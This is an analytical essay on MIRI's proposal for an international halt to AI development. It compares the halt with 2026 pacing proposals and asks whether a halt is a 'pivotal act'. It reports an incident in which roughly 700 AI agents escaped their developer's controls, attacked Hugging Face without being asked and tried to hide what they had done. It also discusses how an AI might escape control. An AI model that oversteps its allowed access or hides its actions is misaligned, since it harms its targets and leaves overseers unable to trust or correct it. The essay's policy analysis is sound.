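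Some of the report's most serious critics also wanted governments to take control of AI development. In the online discussion, they preferred "Plan A", or controlled takeoff. Under this plan, an international agreement would end the race but let development continue slowly under supervision until it produced the most powerful AIs that people could confidently control. Researchers would then use those AIs to help solve alignment.

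One of these critics agreed that a halt might have to last for decades but thought the report blurred the difference between "might" and "must". The critic argued that researchers make faster progress not only with more time but also with more money, more computing and smarter AIs to experiment on, and that the agreement would restrict the last two. If alignment turned out to be solvable fairly soon, a halt that slowed the research could waste the opportunity to solve it.

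Critics worried mainly that the halt would not last. They had tested this kind of agreement in war games, and it had often broken down. Over thirty years, a government could change its mind or a company could break away. Plan A would use whatever time there was to do as much safety research as possible, and could still fall back on making people smarter if the AIs proved too dangerous.

The critics also complained that there was no plan for ending the halt. Defenders answered that MIRI had always wanted humanity to build superintelligence eventually, and that the governing body could change the rules once researchers made a convincing case that they could proceed safely. They saw no point in specifying the details in advance, because people would know much more by then. In the meantime, safety researchers who needed a larger experiment could ask for an exemption.

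The report partly supports the defenders. Scher and colleagues suggest that the halt might end when alignment researchers have years of success behind them, when experts agree that their methods work, and when governments can prevent misuse and have set up a single, closely monitored project. They do not explain how the council would decide that these conditions had been met. Under their voting rules, either founder could keep the halt in place forever, and the two together could end it even if every other country objected. Under the website draft, any member could block an amendment, but a majority of the fifteen could raise the training limit without an amendment.

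One critic replied that once the governing body began approving more powerful AIs, the world would be following Plan A anyway. A defender agreed that the two plans were close, and saw the halt as Plan A with two or three more steps. The defender also expected any agreement to take at least a year, and more likely three. By then, on this view, AI would already be about as powerful as was safe, so the supervised progress the critics wanted could not safely go ahead.

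A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that any agreement has a 3% chance of collapsing each year, and count every collapse as a failure. A halt of 30 years survives with a probability of 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. If people then have a 60% chance of having solved alignment, the halt succeeds 24% of the time. Plan A might need only ten years, which it survives 74% of the time. If the more powerful AIs then help people solve alignment with a probability of 50%, Plan A succeeds with a probability of

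0.74 × 0.5 × (1 − r),

where r is the chance that one of those AIs escapes control first. If r is 20%, Plan A succeeds about 30% of the time and is the better choice. If r is 50%, it succeeds only 18% of the time. On these invented numbers, the two plans are equally good when r is about 35%.

The critics thought people could probably control AIs capable enough to do important safety research, perhaps even some that were moderately superhuman. The defenders thought any AI able to do the hardest parts of that research would already be too dangerous to trust.

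## 2026: the halt beside company and government plans for slower development

In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman of California held up a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in Congress. But early that year, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* introduced an interview with Soares by saying that people had stopped talking about the end of the world. It recalled that famous scientists had once travelled the world warning of extinction, and said that people had since begun using AI for school, work and their children's birthday parties.

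By the end of November, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were both proposing limits on AI development. Neither of them wanted MIRI's halt.

### The summer's break-ins

Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien describe what had happened in between in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, a post marking the book's anniversary on 16 September. By March, they write, Anthropic's model Mythos could hack as well as a nation-state. In May, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) began escaping OpenAI's controls and reached the internet, and by July they were breaking into other companies' systems. OpenAI disclosed some of this at the end of July, and in August the incidents turned out to be much worse than it had first implied.

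The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 OpenAI agents hacked it in July, and many tried to hide what they had done, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026). Soares told an interviewer that the incident gave him hope because it had demonstrated parts of his argument to the public without, as far as anyone knew, doing lasting harm.

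It does support part of the argument, because the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, as one would expect if developers cannot choose an AI's aims precisely. It is much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would defeat humanity. Two of the book's reviewers, Collier and Kraus, had expected people to learn from early failures of this kind. The plans that followed were attempts to learn from this one, and they differ mainly in their estimates of how long the learning will take.

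Soares had not become more optimistic overall. He thought it more likely than not that humanity had less than ten years left, and he had stopped saving for retirement about a decade earlier. He also expected a real escaped AI to act faster than the fictional one in the book. To enforce a halt, he could imagine supporting airstrikes on Canadian data centres if Canada had a real chance of building a superintelligence. In 2023 readers had mostly pictured such strikes on Russia or China, but MIRI's argument also applies to allies. Asked what he would do with unlimited money, Soares said he would buy the chip supply chain and stop selling chips to AI developers.

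### What the companies and governments proposed

On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later had 1,171. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it.

In the letter, employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Governments and companies could use these tools to gain time later if they needed it. The employees did not specify what the tools would be or who would decide to use them. Some news reports, such as ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), overstated the request as a demand for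 slower development.

The employees asked only for a way to control the field's speed. MIRI's off switch is similar, but it could stop the whole field.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down. One reason was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was the Hugging Face incident, which had convinced him that a swarm more capable than OpenAI's but no better aligned could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

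Amodei still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. The models of that year were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. In 2021, Yudkowsky had asked what a delay would be for and found no good answer. Amodei now thought researchers could use the time to study how current models misbehave, and that an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the danger.

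On 30 November Amodei published proposals for a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, sets out its main requirements, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally.
- The government or licensed testers would examine the models, and could block both their release and further training.
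- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days.
- If a model passed certain thresholds of ability without matching gains in safety and security, the company could not continue to train or deploy it.

Anthropic had begun to follow some of this voluntarily. It promised not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research for 14 days after training it. It also postponed pre-training, the first main stage of building its next model, from November until at least January. Amodei could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic paused the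 general release of new frontier models and began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei called these measures experiments, so Anthropic could drop them.

On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the leading companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), developers could pass each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards. OpenAI suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December that companies could easily game this measure and that it misses much of what makes a model capable.

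The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, also made a statement that day, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, calling on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain planned to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

| Proposal | What it limits | Who decides | What triggers it | How anyone checks | When it ends |
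|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt | Training, large groups of chips and some research | The United States and China, then other members | Nothing further once the treaty is in force | Chip registers and inspectors | When the council judges that superintelligence can be built safely, perhaps after decades |
| Employees' letter | The speed of automated AI development | Left open | Left open | With tools that people have yet to develop | Left open |
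| Amodei's law | Use of new models to build better ones, and training without matching safeguards | The US government | A much more capable model, or one that passes a threshold | Licensed testers and evaluators inside companies | After 60 to 90 days, or once safeguards catch up |
| OpenAI's limits | How far AI exceeds human ability | The companies, by agreement | A model reaching the next limit | Perplexity scores | When developers show adequate safeguards |
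| Manchester Compact | AI outside human control | Governments that join | Nothing; the principle always applies | Independent checks | Never |

### How much time a waiting period buys

Amodei wants the waiting period because AI that builds better AI might improve faster and faster, until nobody can keep up. A simplified example shows what the wait would achieve. Suppose that a company needs 180 days to build a new model, and that each model halves the time needed to build the next. Ten models then take

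180 + 90 + 45 + … ≈ 360 days,

and the last few arrive within hours or days of one another. If the company must wait w days before each model can help build its successor, the tenth arrives after about

360 + 9w days.

That is about 16 months with Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait and a little over three years with a 90-day wait. The longer wait adds about 2.2 years, close to the "extra year or two" Amodei hopes for, and would limit the company to about four generations a year. The true gain would be smaller, because the company's staff and older models could keep working during each wait.

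The waiting period does not limit how capable the tenth model can be. If researchers can learn to align such a model in three years, the wait may save everyone. MIRI thinks the work could take several generations of researchers, in which case the law would postpone the disaster by about two years.

The wait is also hard for one country to sustain alone. Amodei notes that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If Chinese developers did not slow down, two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead. His September plan therefore includes international coordination, and in November he praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents. The hotline may help in an emergency but does not oblige either country to slow down.

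### A step toward a halt, or a substitute for one?

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely.

The first reason is a strong argument against the United States stopping alone. It is weaker against MIRI's treaty, under which China would stop at the same time, although Amodei could reply that nobody knows how to make sure China did. MIRI agrees that humanity would lose a great deal by never building superintelligence. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the third reason. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, so he and MIRI disagree more about whether it can be than about what to do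 if it can't.

Altman also came close to MIRI's reasoning. He told the UN Security Council in September that it did not matter whether people put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, 1% or 0.1%, because none of these was "remotely acceptable" (Bryant, 2026, *A.I. policy paralysis at a time of A.I. panic*). Taken literally, this means no one should train a frontier model until its developers can show that the risk is below 0.1%. MIRI doubts that anyone can show this for a superintelligence, but Altman evidently expects that developers can, since his limits are meant to rise.

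The thresholds in Amodei's law could work in much the same way. The law's effect would depend heavily on who the testers were and what proof they would accept. Testers who shared MIRI's view of alignment would never find that a more capable model had safeguards to match, and frontier training in the United States would stop. The same model might be approved in weeks if the testers shared Anthropic's view.

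Two critics did not want to leave that judgement to Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the AI industry should police itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's November proposals partly address this concern, because they would give the government and outside testers power over Anthropic too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected to Anthropic's whole strategy of trying to raise the industry's standards by being both successful and careful, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz argued that this also pushes other companies to build superintelligence faster, and that Anthropic's own standards are still woefully inadequate.

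MIRI's earlier positions give it reasons both to welcome pacing and to distrust it. A pacing law could give governments ways to measure AI progress, outsiders inside the companies and a legal power to block training, all of which they would need for an off switch. But MIRI had also warned in 2024 that compromises could weaken a law until it no longer kept anyone alive. A government that had just passed a 90-day waiting period might well think it had dealt with the problem. MIRI had also already rejected a single international project, which could have developed AI at any pace, so on this view slowing down is not enough.

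The best argument for treating pacing as a step is that a treaty takes time. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) expected superintelligence around early 2028 without a slowdown. One defender of MIRI's treaty had expected an agreement to take one to three years. If negotiations had begun in November 2026 and taken three years, the treaty would have come into force almost two years after superintelligence arrived, by Jurkovic's forecast. A supporter of a halt who accepts that forecast should therefore want a faster measure first.

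Jurkovic recommended pressing the companies to adopt "aggressive pacing or a pause" within six to twelve months, without waiting for governments, and lobbying California for a law or an executive order. He thought lobbying Congress or the Trump administration would be most promising after an incident about ten times as severe as the one at Hugging Face. This advice differs sharply from MIRI's. In 2022 Yudkowsky thought restraint by the leading companies would gain only a year or two before others caught up. If Jurkovic is right about the timing, a year or two might be enough to negotiate a treaty, but only if governments used the time to do so.

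### Did MIRI bring this about?

Amodei said he changed his mind because of faster progress and the Hugging Face incident, which gives MIRI no obvious role. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter, cited the approaching automation of AI research. The timing fits these explanations better than it fits the book, which had been on sale for ten months when the letter appeared. If the book had been the main cause, there would probably have been more alarm in the spring, when the makers of Soares's podcast interview thought the public had lost interest.

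However, people do not always know or report what influenced them. The clearest personal connection is with Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their work might wipe out humanity before 2030. By Gioino's account, Coxon had contacted Soares a day or two earlier. Soares suggested that he consider organising his coworkers instead of leaving. Soares later said he was very glad that Coxon ignored the advice.

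Coxon's post made headlines around the world. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and previously worked at MIRI, responded by putting the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. People with ties to MIRI therefore helped start September's wave of warnings, but that doesn't mean MIRI caused it. Coxon seems to have been close to resigning before he spoke to Soares, and Hubinger had spent years at Anthropic forming his own view of the evidence.

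Soares wrote in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026) that a weaker version of his view had "gone mainstream" among AI researchers. This was the view that rushing to build superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of extinction. He pointed to the employees who had resigned or raised the alarm that week, but they are not a representative sample, and the large survey of late 2023 had found a median of 5%. Even a mainstream belief in a 10% risk would not show that researchers wanted a halt, since Amodei, for example, takes the danger seriously but rejects a halt.

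At least one person trying to influence governments found the book useful. In the forum post *today might be my last birthday*, this person writes that they once assumed governments could not respond sanely to the race to superintelligence, but no longer do. The post lists several things that made officials and others easier to reach, including endorsements of the book by important people, the 2023 statement on extinction risk and Geoffrey Hinton's decision to leave Google and speak out. This is believable evidence that the book helped people reach officials, but the post names it as one cause among several.

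The government's response is even harder to trace to MIRI. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceX supported Amodei's September proposal within hours, and that officials in Washington then called it a hoax. By November, however, Amodei could cite a White House Accord on Super Intelligence that advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Congressman Sherman thought the book worth showing to colleagues in January, but that isn't evidence that it changed any law.

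MIRI may have affected how people understood the incidents, though this is the hardest possibility to test. Without two decades of arguments about AIs that pursue aims their makers did not choose, people might have treated the attack on Hugging Face as an ordinary security failure. But the agents' behaviour alone might have convinced engineers that it was something else. A survey asking the letter's signatories what changed their minds, and when, would help to distinguish these explanations, although it would rely on their memories.

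MIRI, meanwhile, was still trying to persuade the public. In November it launched an advertising campaign against superintelligence, made with the agency Don't Panic, and planned a video in cinemas and outdoor advertisements in New York. Its chief executive said the public had never agreed to the risks and should be able to "say no". In 2024, MIRI had instead concentrated on policymakers and on explaining its reasoning directly.

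rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, doubted that the video would convince anyone new. It warns that superintelligence threatens everything people love, but does not define superintelligence or explain why it would be dangerous. Some viewers, rcc thought, might even confuse it with President Trump's use of "Super Intelligence" as a new name for AI. Others replied that films had already made the idea familiar, that many people respond to feelings before arguments, and that any advertising was better than none. The 2023 surveys cannot settle this, because they tested items that explained the danger, and the new video leaves most of the explanation to a website.

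## Is an agreed halt a pivotal act?

A halt that left humanity's chances roughly unchanged would not be a pivotal act by MIRI's narrow standard. Whether a halt counts as one also matters to people who disliked the 2017 plan because it might let a small group decide for everyone. They have reason to ask whether the halt is the same idea, carried out through treaties instead of an AI.

| | 2017 plan | Agreed halt |
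|---|---|---|
| Effect on the outcome | Ends the acute risk period | Suspends the danger for as long as it holds |
| Who acts | One well-run project | The United States and China, then other governments |
| Means | An aligned task AI that automates a few science and engineering jobs | A treaty, inspectors, limits on chips and research, and force as a last resort |
| Event or upkeep | Mainly an event | Constant upkeep |
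| What follows | A stable period in which people improve their judgement and solve alignment fully | Time to make people smarter, so that they can solve alignment |

The plans are most alike in their goal, which is for humanity to escape the immediate danger first and then take its time over superintelligence.

An agreed halt and a pivotal act differ less in who acts than the table suggests. MIRI wrote in 2017 that anyone from a small Silicon Valley startup to a large multinational collaboration might develop the first AGI. The well-run project could therefore have belonged to several governments. It needed a technical lead and good management, but not the rest of the world's consent.

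The contrast between a single event and constant upkeep isn't absolute either. One forum commenter pointed out that burning all GPUs would not be a pivotal act by itself, because factories could make more. Someone would have to keep stopping them, and under the old plan they would have had a very powerful AI to help. A treaty would instead rely on inspectors, whose governments would have to keep paying them and wanting them there.

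### The case that MIRI kept the idea

Yudkowsky defines a pivotal act by its effect and leaves open who produces that effect and how. A treaty between governments can therefore meet the definition, just as an action by an AI can.

Rohin Shah has described how people forget this. He hoped that researchers would find a cheap way to align AI, that nearly everyone would use it, and that regulation would cover the rest. He expected Yudkowsky to say that this would count as a pivotal act, since it would end the acute risk period, but that nobody would find such a method in time. Some people who had learned the term from Yudkowsky instead noticed that Shah's plan included nothing as dramatic as melting GPUs, and concluded that it must end in extinction.

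The same ambiguity arose in a 2023 forum exchange. *My current theory of change to mitigate existential risk* (mesaoptimizer, 2023) named two main ways to delay superintelligence. One was a unilateral pivotal act, which mesaoptimizer opposed because it would destroy trust and intensify the race. The other was for governments to slow AI research and investment, which might give alignment researchers a decade or two.

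A commenter objected that a pivotal act need not be unilateral. The commenter's worry about an international moratorium was that, with the enforcement tools available, it probably would not last until human researchers had worked out alignment.

mesaoptimizer replied that the post had meant acts relying on superhuman tools, and that these would remain unilateral in practice even if a government carried them out. mesaoptimizer could not imagine enough agreement to launch one inside an American intelligence agency, let alone between the United States and the European Union. Nearly everyone with influence over the world's future would be taken by surprise, and the resulting chaos and conflict might make extinction more likely even if superintelligence came later.

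The commenter answered that the obstacles to a moratorium were political, and that nothing physical would stop one from lasting as long as necessary, since GPUs "don't grow on trees". The commenter also argued that "a conventional moratorium that actually helps is also a pivotal act".

mesaoptimizer's objection doesn't apply very well to MIRI's halt. Governments would negotiate it openly, and Yudkowsky wanted them to announce well in advance what they would do to a country that broke it. The commenter's claim is sound as a reading of the definition, but it depends heavily on the words "actually helps". A moratorium that governments abandon after five years, with alignment no closer, would not qualify.

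The commenter also suggested combining the two plans. Task AIs could improve computer security and the monitoring of chips, which would make a moratorium easier to enforce. They could also speed up medical research, so people would lose less by waiting. Alignment researchers could meanwhile learn from building gradually stronger task AIs. MIRI's draft treaty would allow some of the medical work, but its enforcement does not depend on a task AI.

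MIRI still used the language of the 2017 plan after it had adopted the halt. In the January 2024 strategy, Bourgon wrote that humanity might now take on "a new megaproject squarely aimed at ending the acute risk period". This is good evidence that the goal had not changed, but weaker evidence that MIRI saw the treaty as the pivotal act, because Bourgon had already mentioned government regulation and presented the megaproject as a further possibility. He didn't explain what the megaproject would be, and it could have been the halt, a programme to make people smarter, or both.

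### The case that MIRI gave it up

Unlike the 2017 plan, the halt does not depend on using AGI. By 2025 MIRI had also rejected a single international AI project with no competitors, so it objected to AGI itself as well as to the people who might control it.

A forum critic of pivotal acts thought the idea tried to turn a political problem into a technological one. The critic wrote that "Do not build AGI" restricts people's freedom, and that either a majority can agree on the rule and enforce it against a minority, or a minority can use overwhelming power to enforce it against everyone else. The critic considered "pivotal act" a euphemism for the second method, and said that if the whole world agreed on such an act, it would be regulation. On this view, MIRI has given up pivotal acts entirely by asking for a treaty.

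Someone more sympathetic to pivotal acts replied that regulation strong enough to stop people from training an AI across many home computers would also be quite authoritarian. The critic agreed that every option was bad.

The critic's distinction is useful, but MIRI's halt would not rest entirely on consent. An agreement between the United States and China, which contain about a fifth of the world's people, would represent far more of humanity than a company's board does. But a country that refused to join and then lost a data centre to an airstrike would probably feel that a powerful minority had imposed the halt on it.

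A halt by treaty also needs continuous cooperation from governments, whose leaders and positions change. The old plan was designed to avoid this dependence on politics, since a working task AI would not have needed other developers' cooperation.

Adam Scherlis, replying to a critic of pivotal acts, thought the real disagreement was about whether anyone could persuade institutions. People who discussed unilateral acts were imagining a world in which they feared AGI but most organisations did not. Saying that the problem was the United Nations' job would not help them in that world. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," Scherlis wrote. People who thought they could persuade the UN generally did not want a unilateral act.

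MIRI's change of strategy can be explained without supposing that it came to value consent more. In 2024, Bourgon attributed the change to less hope for a technical solution and more hope of persuading people. Neither reason is a moral objection to the old plan. If MIRI's leaders had thought they could build a safe task AI, they would have had little stated reason to prefer a treaty.

### Is it a pivotal process?

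Critch's term seems to suit a treaty better. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he argued that sharing the work among many actors was safer because the world would change piece by piece, and easier because no single institution would alarm everyone by planning to transform it. His example, the worldwide system for shutting down rogue AI, included a much more secure internet and a network of devices that could disable computers with electromagnetic pulses.

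Yudkowsky answered that the example sounded mild only because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He wrote that he had talked about burning all GPUs because he wanted to be frank about how scary such things are.

The same questions apply to the halt, and the draft treaty covers most of them, including what would happen to a country that refused. Yudkowsky had asked Critch for answers specific enough to criticise. The treaty's answers are that specific, and they also confirm Yudkowsky's suspicion that a process can be frightening.

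One reader of Critch's essay suggested that a pivotal process might end with nobody building autonomous AGI until someone had solved alignment, which is close to MIRI's later policy. Another participant agreed this was possible but did not expect anyone to find a workable version, and gave a Manhattan Project for alignment much better odds.

Bensinger was sceptical too. In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he welcomed discussion of processes and said people should choose one if it proved the most likely to succeed. But he gave only about a 2–5% chance that, if the future is saved, a process will have saved it. He preferred acts such as using AGI to run thousands of fast copies of the best thinkers, who could watch AI projects around the world and step in before anything dangerous happened.

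Bensinger's figure measures a process's share of humanity's hope, not how much hope there is. If humanity's chance of survival was 1%, a process supplied at most a twentieth of that. By January 2024, MIRI thought policy was unlikely to work, but more likely than any other plan it knew. If Bensinger's estimate was typical of MIRI in 2022, and a treaty counts as a process, then the share of hope MIRI placed in a process had risen a great deal in about a year and a half, whether or not the total had changed.

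The halt fits Critch's description of a process because many governments, chip makers and inspectors would each take part. Its timing fits less well. Critch liked processes partly because they can be gradual, but under the draft treaty, governments would locate the largest data centres on the first day. A gradual halt would give developers time to hide chips or finish training a dangerous AI.

Bensinger also noted that "safer" can mean either less likely to cause a bad outcome or less likely to be followed by one. His example was the American drug regulator's ban on Covid tests early in the pandemic. The ban reduced the risk that a test would do harm, but the lack of testing led to much more harm. In the same way, a gentle agreement that left the race running would do no damage itself but would not save anyone. Anyone who calls a halt a "process" is describing how people carry it out, and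 would still have to show that it was pivotal.

### What the halt is for

In a 2022 discussion of the term, one participant complained that people had begun to use "pivotal act" for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. Another replied that a delay can qualify if it comes with a way to use the time to reach a good outcome. For example, a six-year delay would be enough if someone had a second plan that needed only those six years to work. Without such a plan, the delay has to be able to last as long as necessary.

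Yudkowsky and Soares's preferred second plan is human intelligence augmentation, making people smarter so that they can solve alignment. Yudkowsky already had this in mind in 2023, when he said in an interview after the TIME article that it was why he had considered exempting AIs that work only on biology. He didn't expect anyone to solve alignment within a few years. He thought making people smarter had a chance of going right, while making an extremely smart AI realistically had none.

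He and Soares give their reasons on their book's website, in *Why would making humans smarter help?*. They think people are not yet intelligent enough for their confidence in a solution to be good evidence that it works. Alchemists were in this position and were reliably fooled, although someone who understands nuclear physics well enough to turn lead into gold ought to be able to tell that their knowledge differs from an alchemist's hunch.

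Scientists usually get away with such mistakes because experiments eventually correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares think a failed experiment with superintelligence would kill everyone, so they want people who can get the answer right from very little evidence, as Einstein did when he worked out general relativity long before anyone could test it with clocks in orbit. They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein would notice when they were rationalising and would no longer expect clever ideas to work when they won't.

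Many AI researchers would give this job to AI. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that could solve a problem the best humans can't would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its proposals. Smarter humans, by contrast, would start with roughly the same emotions and social motives as everyone else.

Bourgon reported in the 2024 strategy that Soares also thought officials could much more easily judge whether a programme to make people smarter had worked than whether AI development could safely resume. He argued that misjudging the programme would also do far less harm.

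This plan clearly descends from Yudkowsky's old example of uploading fifty researchers. The halt would protect an attempt at much the same thing, with biologists replacing the task AI, but the world would have to wait much longer. Researchers with ordinary brains would need a 27-year halt to do the thinking that the uploaded researchers could do in a day.

In *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, a reader had already noticed that MIRI kept adding stages to its plan. In the reader's account, MIRI had once wanted to build a Sovereign directly, then a task AI followed by a Sovereign, and by 2017 perhaps a minimal aligned AGI before either. The reader also guessed that brain emulation and intelligence enhancement were among the other technologies that might end the acute risk period. The new plan starts with a treaty, followed by enhancement, then alignment, and finally superintelligence.

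Yudkowsky and Soares do not ask supporters of a halt to accept all of this. They call augmentation one of several paths that avoid AI, and say people can argue later about whether to ban or subsidise it. This makes it easier to build a coalition, and means that governments could agree to a halt without agreeing on how to use the time.

Such a halt could still be worthwhile. One forum user thought humanity was no more likely to align a superintelligence than *Homo erectus* would have been to align *Homo sapiens*, but supported a halt because each year of it would give people another year of life. With about eight billion people alive, that is an enormous benefit. But the halt would not be a pivotal act, because the danger would be as great when it ended as it was before.

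### Too slow, or too dangerous?

When MIRI published its 2024 strategy, one reader objected that extremely dangerous AI was probably only a few years away, while mind uploading or serious enhancement of human intelligence was many decades away. The reader added that selecting embryos for intelligence over several generations might take a century or two, and that the resulting people would still think far more slowly than machines.

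Yudkowsky and Soares agree that augmentation cannot win a race. They write that it is not a plan for avoiding death in 2028 or 2032, and that even people well beyond Einstein's level probably couldn't align a superintelligence under the pressure of an arms race, so they want the halt first. This order answers the objection, but it requires a longer treaty, because they also expect the augmented researchers to need years or decades for the alignment work.

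How much longer the wait would be depends on the method. If scientists took ten years to learn to edit embryos safely for intelligence, and the first children took 25 years to grow up and learn the subject, the research would begin in year 35. A treatment that worked on adults would avoid most of that delay. In a discussion called *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, someone whose company is working toward both methods said that each would require many genetic edits at once. Progress was slow, though the company had found several new ways to make editing more efficient. This person still thought alignment was most likely to come from smart people working on it now. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is "very uncertain" whether the plan would work, though they have spoken to biologists who see promising approaches.

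Another reader of the 2024 strategy argued that if a halt might be short or fragile, scientists should build up the field beforehand so they could use the halt from its first day. A third suggested that before giving up on present-day minds, the field should try the simpler step of training people for alignment in a longer intensive programme. Nobody had tried this, although students routinely spend five or six years on two degrees.

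Other critics worry about what the smarter people would do. One argued that anybody terrified of machines smarter than humans should not be comfortable with people who have IQs above 300 and still have ordinary drives for status. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that they want much more modest changes, just enough for people to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence. They agree that it is reasonable to fear a power grab, and to reduce the risk they would choose visibly altruistic people, increase their intelligence slowly, and put them in an institution with good incentives.

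This reply works better for biological enhancement than for uploading, which Bourgon gave as the example of what Yudkowsky and Soares wanted in 2024. A commenter then warned that even the nicest person, running as a superintelligence for millions of subjective years, could accidentally destroy everyone, for instance in a physics experiment. Another suggested uploading many people with different values and improving them slowly, so that none became much more powerful than the rest. Whoever enforced that would have to supervise people smarter than themselves.

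Another objection to augmentation is that some of the people made smarter would work on AGI. tsvibt (2025), who works on augmentation and defends it in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, accepts that this concern is valid. The defence begins with a "reversal test". Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would reduce the danger, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest, so a higher level is probably safer. tsvibt acknowledges that this is not a proof. The test compares levels of intelligence but largely leaves out timing, and a world with more geniuses might build AGI before it learned to align one.

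A better argument is that extra intelligence helps alignment more than it helps reckless development. People trying to build AGI can learn from repeated failures, because a failed attempt kills nobody, while people trying to align a superintelligence have only one attempt and so depend much more on understanding the problem in advance. tsvibt also expects smarter developers to see the danger more clearly and find it harder to dismiss warnings from people obviously more capable than themselves.

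Augmentation could strengthen or weaken the halt. tsvibt thinks that if millions of brilliant people were already curing diseases, the public would have less reason to gamble on AGI, which would make a treaty easier to keep. But more people would also be capable of inventing an algorithm that runs on a few unmonitored chips, and just one of them doing so in secret could undermine the halt.

### How long it would have to last

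Yudkowsky's deck of cards can help estimate whether a halt would be pivotal. Suppose that 10% of the aces are red, meaning humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome if development continues. If the halt lasts until augmentation has succeeded and the smarter researchers have done their work, 90% of the aces are red, and the chance rises to 90%. If the treaty collapses earlier, the chance is still 10%. Yudkowsky gave these figures for the cards, and they are used here only as an illustration.

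Let s be the probability that the treaty survives each year, and T the number of years the work takes. The chance of a good outcome is then

0.9 × sᵀ + 0.1 × (1 − sᵀ) = 0.1 + 0.8 × sᵀ.

If the work takes 20 years and the treaty has a 97% chance of surviving each year, the treaty has a 54% chance of lasting long enough, and the chance of a good outcome is also about 54%. If the treaty's chance of surviving each year is 90%, it has only a 12% chance of lasting long enough, and the chance of a good outcome is about 20%.

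| Treaty's chance of surviving each year | Work takes 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 75% | 64% |
| 97% | 69% | 54% | 34% |
| 90% | 38% | 20% | 11% |

Yudkowsky did not say how far below 90% the chance of survival could fall before the change stopped being pivotal. His logarithmic scale from 2022 allows a rough comparison. Raising the chance from 10% to 90% doubles the odds of survival about 6.3 times, while raising it from 10% to 54% doubles them 3.4 times, and from 10% to 20% a little more than once. The sturdier treaty "drastically" raises the probability of a win on any ordinary reading of the word. The weaker one takes 20 years of inspections to double a small chance, which is well worth doing but hard to call decisive.

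The table optimistically assumes that augmentation works. If augmentation had only an even chance of working, and humanity otherwise faced the old odds, the 54% would fall to about 32%. A collapse of the treaty might also leave people worse off than if they had never stopped, because better chips could have accumulated in the meantime. If the chance after a collapse were 5% instead of 10%, the weaker treaty would give about 15% over 20 years. If a collapse meant certain extinction, it would give 11%, barely better than no treaty.

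In Yudkowsky's analogy, a temporary halt without a second plan delays the drawing of the cards but doesn't change the deck, so the chance remains 10% however long the halt lasts. A permanent halt would be the joker.

The same treaty could be a pivotal act or only a delay, depending on how long governments kept it and what people did in the meantime. On these figures, supporters would gain more by making a weak treaty more likely to last than by speeding up the research. If the treaty has a 90% chance of surviving each year, cutting the research from 20 years to 10 raises the chance of a good outcome by 18 percentage points. Keeping the research at 20 years but raising the treaty's yearly chance of survival to 97% adds 34 points.
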